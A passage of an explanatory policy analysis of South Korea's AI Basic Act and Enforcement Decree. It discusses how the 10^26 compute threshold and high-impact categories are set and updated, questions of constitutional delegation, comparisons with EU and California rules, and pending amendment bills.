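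This comparison is too generous to the Decree, because changing one number in a statute is much easier than passing a new statute. The Assembly has shown it can amend the Act quickly. It passed Law No. 21311 on 31 December 2025, three weeks before the Act took effect, according to DLA Piper. That law renamed and enlarged the presidential AI council, defined training data and provided for AI research institutes, none of which caused much dispute. An amendment to the compute figure might take longer, since American companies and Korean rights groups want opposite things.

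A decree also gets more scrutiny of its costs than most bills do. The government has to analyse the effects of new regulation in its own drafts, but individual legislators don't have to do this for their bills. So for now the ministry is more likely than the Assembly to provide the assessment that Jeong Jun-hwa wants before any new AI regulation.

So far the ministry hasn't used the flexibility. It could have reconsidered both thresholds when it amended the Decree in July 2026, six months after the first version took effect.

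The new version, Decree No. 36506, which DLA Piper says sets out the details of the amended Act, almost certainly did not change either threshold. In August, BSA commented on a draft notice that still used the same three safety tests, and a compliance guide that month listed the same ten fields. ZDNet Korea reported the 10^26 figure again in November. Companies had asked for more clarity, but on the day the amendments took effect, Edaily reported that the industry was still questioning the criteria for high-impact AI.

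The July changes created a procedure for confirming AI products for public procurement. Lee Kwang-wook points out that this is separate from asking the ministry whether a system is high-impact. A company could easily confuse the two and assume that it has no high-impact duties for a product the state is willing to buy.

The ministry may have had good reason to wait, since the technology test reduces the pressure to raise the 10^26 threshold. But a power to update the threshold is less useful if nobody has to consider using it, and Article 32 sets no date for a review.

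The ministry can act quickly. It proposed the changes in May, and the President approved them on 20 July, so a new compute figure could probably take effect within a few months.

### One day's notice

Speed makes compliance harder for companies, as they found when the first Decree applied on 22 January 2026, a day after it was signed. Korea's law on promulgation calls for at least 30 days between the publication of a decree that imposes duties and its application, unless there is a special and urgent reason. The Act's start date left little choice, because the compute track would have begun without a threshold if the Decree had applied later than the Act.

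The President would have had to sign the decree by 23 December to give companies 30 days' notice. The public consultation closed only the day before, so the ministry would have had no time to read the comments. It needed to start the consultation in October at the latest, and it had a draft ready by then.

The late signature probably did little harm on the compute track. The ministry had published the 10^26 figure in September, and the few developers near it have lawyers who follow such drafts. The high-impact track affects many more companies, and they depended on guidelines that the ministry finalised on the day the Act took effect.

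The grace period for fines and investigations makes up for some of this, but it doesn't help a company that designed a product around a draft and then has to change the product.

### Narrowing a law without amending it

Park's more serious complaint is that the ministry changed the logic of the Act by making rules when it should have asked the Assembly to amend the Act. He argues that the ministry's main strategy was to shrink the Act's scope. The ministry did so mainly by treating employers as users and by limiting much of the high-impact category to full automation.

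The ministry had to do both through guidelines because Article 2 allows the Decree to add high-impact fields but not to remove or narrow them. The guidelines needed no cabinet discussion or presidential signature, but they also don't bind the courts, so companies can't rely on the narrower reading of the law.

This weakens the case against decrees as such. If the Assembly had allowed the Decree to define each field more closely, the ministry could have limited the hiring field to fully automated systems in a binding text. That rule might have been just as bad for job applicants, but companies would have known whether it covered their systems, and rights groups would have had something clear to oppose.

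The Decree also loosens the Act in places, so a company could follow the Decree and still lose in court. For example, the Decree accepts a statement in a manual or on packaging, but Park thinks it uncertain whether this satisfies the Act's duty to notify users in advance.

Park proposes keeping the basic questions in the statute, above all who has to protect whom, and using technical standards for the parts that change. In the EU, a company that follows the harmonised standards for high-risk AI will be presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements. Standards bodies can revise such texts without changing anyone's legal role.

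A standard would work well for some of the compute track, such as how to count operations when a developer trains a model partly on another model's output. It would work less well for the threshold figure itself, because how much risk the public should accept before the state steps in is a political question rather than a technical one.

### Article 75 of the Constitution

Article 75 bars the Assembly from giving the President open-ended power to make rules. It allows presidential decrees only on matters that an Act delegates "with the scope specifically defined" and on matters necessary to enforce Acts.

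The Constitutional Court's usual test is whether people can predict the outline of the decree's contents from the Act itself. The Court reads the delegating provision together with the rest of the Act. It demands more precision when the rules restrict rights or lead to penalties, and less when the subject is varied or changes quickly.

Article 32 has weaknesses under this test because it gives no range for the compute figure and no principle for choosing one. Someone who read the Act in January 2025 could not have told whether the figure would be 10^23, which would have covered many Korean developers, or 10^26, which probably covered none.

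The delegation would probably still survive the Court's review. The Act specifies the measure, the duties and the purpose, which is safety. The Court accepts looser delegation for subjects that change quickly, as AI does. A breach of Article 32 also leads to a fine only if the developer ignores an order. Adding a sentence to the Act that limits the duties to the most advanced systems would make the delegation much more secure.

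The power to add high-impact fields is easier to defend. A new field has to significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and the ten existing fields show what kinds of uses the Assembly had in mind. Insurance pricing and automated investing, which 김 reports as unclear cases under the current list, would be fairly predictable additions.

The technology and impact tests in Article 24 of the Decree may also conflict with the Act. Article 32 of the Act imposes safety duties on systems whose training compute is "equal to or greater than" the standard in the Decree, which suggests that the standard is a number. If so, a model above the 10^26 threshold that failed the technology or impact test would fall under the Act but be exempt under the Decree.

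The ministry could answer that "standard" covers qualities as well as quantities, but it is hard to see how a system's training compute can be greater than or equal to a quality. If a court rejected the ministry's reading, it might strike out the two tests and keep the figure, so that every system above 10^26 would have safety duties.

Developers have no reason to challenge the decree's extra tests, which benefit them. A person harmed by an exempt model might challenge the tests in a claim for damages, arguing that the developer should have managed the risk under Article 32. Ordinary courts can decide whether a decree exceeds its Act when a case depends on it, and the Supreme Court makes the final decision. A challenge to Article 32 itself would go to the Constitutional Court.

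### How the EU and California update their figures

The EU and California both wrote their compute figures into legislation, but they change them in different ways.

| | Who can change the figure | Legislature's role |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | The President, by a decree that the ministry drafts | Can object but not block |
| European Union | The Commission, by a delegated act | Parliament or the Council of the EU can block it |
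| California | The Legislature | Has to pass a new law |

Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology, such as more efficient algorithms or chips. Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. It therefore has more freedom than the Korean ministry to change how powerful models are identified, but the EU's legislature can block those changes more easily than Korea's can.

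For high-risk uses, the position is partly reversed. The Korean ministry can add a whole new field, while the Commission can add uses to Annex III only within the annex's eight existing areas and only if they are at least as risky as those already listed.

California considered a system closer to Korea's. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027. SB 53 keeps 10^26 in the statute and has the state's Department of Technology recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

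The Californian review would be a small change to the Korean system. The ministry would keep its power to act quickly, but once a year it would have to explain in public why 10^26 was still right. In 2025, CCIA asked for a periodic review of the figure. Rights groups could use the review to argue for a lower one. A European-style veto would be a bigger change that would let the Assembly stop the ministry from raising the figure so high that the compute track covered nobody.

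### Bills, a task force and a new principle

Legislators have proposed their own changes to the Act without waiting for the ministry. 안 counted nine amendment bills in mid-2026, from members of the Democratic Party, the People Power Party and the Progressive Party. They cover subjects including AI agents, training data, labelling, workers and children. An Assembly official expected more bills because problems were still emerging from the Act's first months in force.

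None of the bills 안 describes would change the 10^26 figure or move it into the Act, but two would affect the thresholds. Jeon Jong-deok's bill would extend the high-impact category to AI that manages workers, which the ministry could already do by decree. Kim Sung-won's bill would let the state designate dangerous models. The ministry needs a new law for that, because Article 32 delegates only a compute standard.

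The ministry is preparing its own amendments. It formed a task force to carry out Item 34 of the Council's action plan, though Park is unsure how much of that item will reach the final bill. The Council left it to the Assembly to decide whom the Act protects and who has duties under it. Other work, such as simplifying records and removing technically impossible requirements, was left to the ministry's rules.

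That division is sensible, except that the Council also wants the ministry's rules to exclude general-purpose models from the high-impact category. This would again let lower-ranking rules narrow the Act, and a court might not accept it.

On 6 November 2026 the Council adopted a framework for all AI legislation. 김 reports that legislators had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in the 29 months to 19 October, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. Under the framework, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act, other existing laws or the rules made under them before they propose a separate statute. Defence and national security are exceptions, because the Act doesn't cover them. The Council also allowed separate laws where speed matters to industry, as with AI data centres.

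The framework gives priority to clarifying companies' existing duties over adding new ones. It allows fast legislation if misuse of AI creates a real danger to life, physical safety or fundamental rights that existing law can't handle. Ha Jung-woo, the Council's standing vice chairman, said the aim was to make the law predictable for companies and reassuring for the public, according to ETNews.

The framework guides ministries, and the Council will monitor whether they follow it. Individual legislators can still introduce any bill they like. The framework also makes the Decree more important, since changing the rules below an Act is now one of the government's preferred options. A ministry that wants to avoid a long debate in the Assembly has a new reason to choose that option.

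ZDNet Korea reported that on 16 November the government said it would improve the AI Basic Act to support innovation by companies. That could mean a bill, a revised Decree or both. A revised Decree could apply within months, while a bill would join the seven that were already before the science committee in August.
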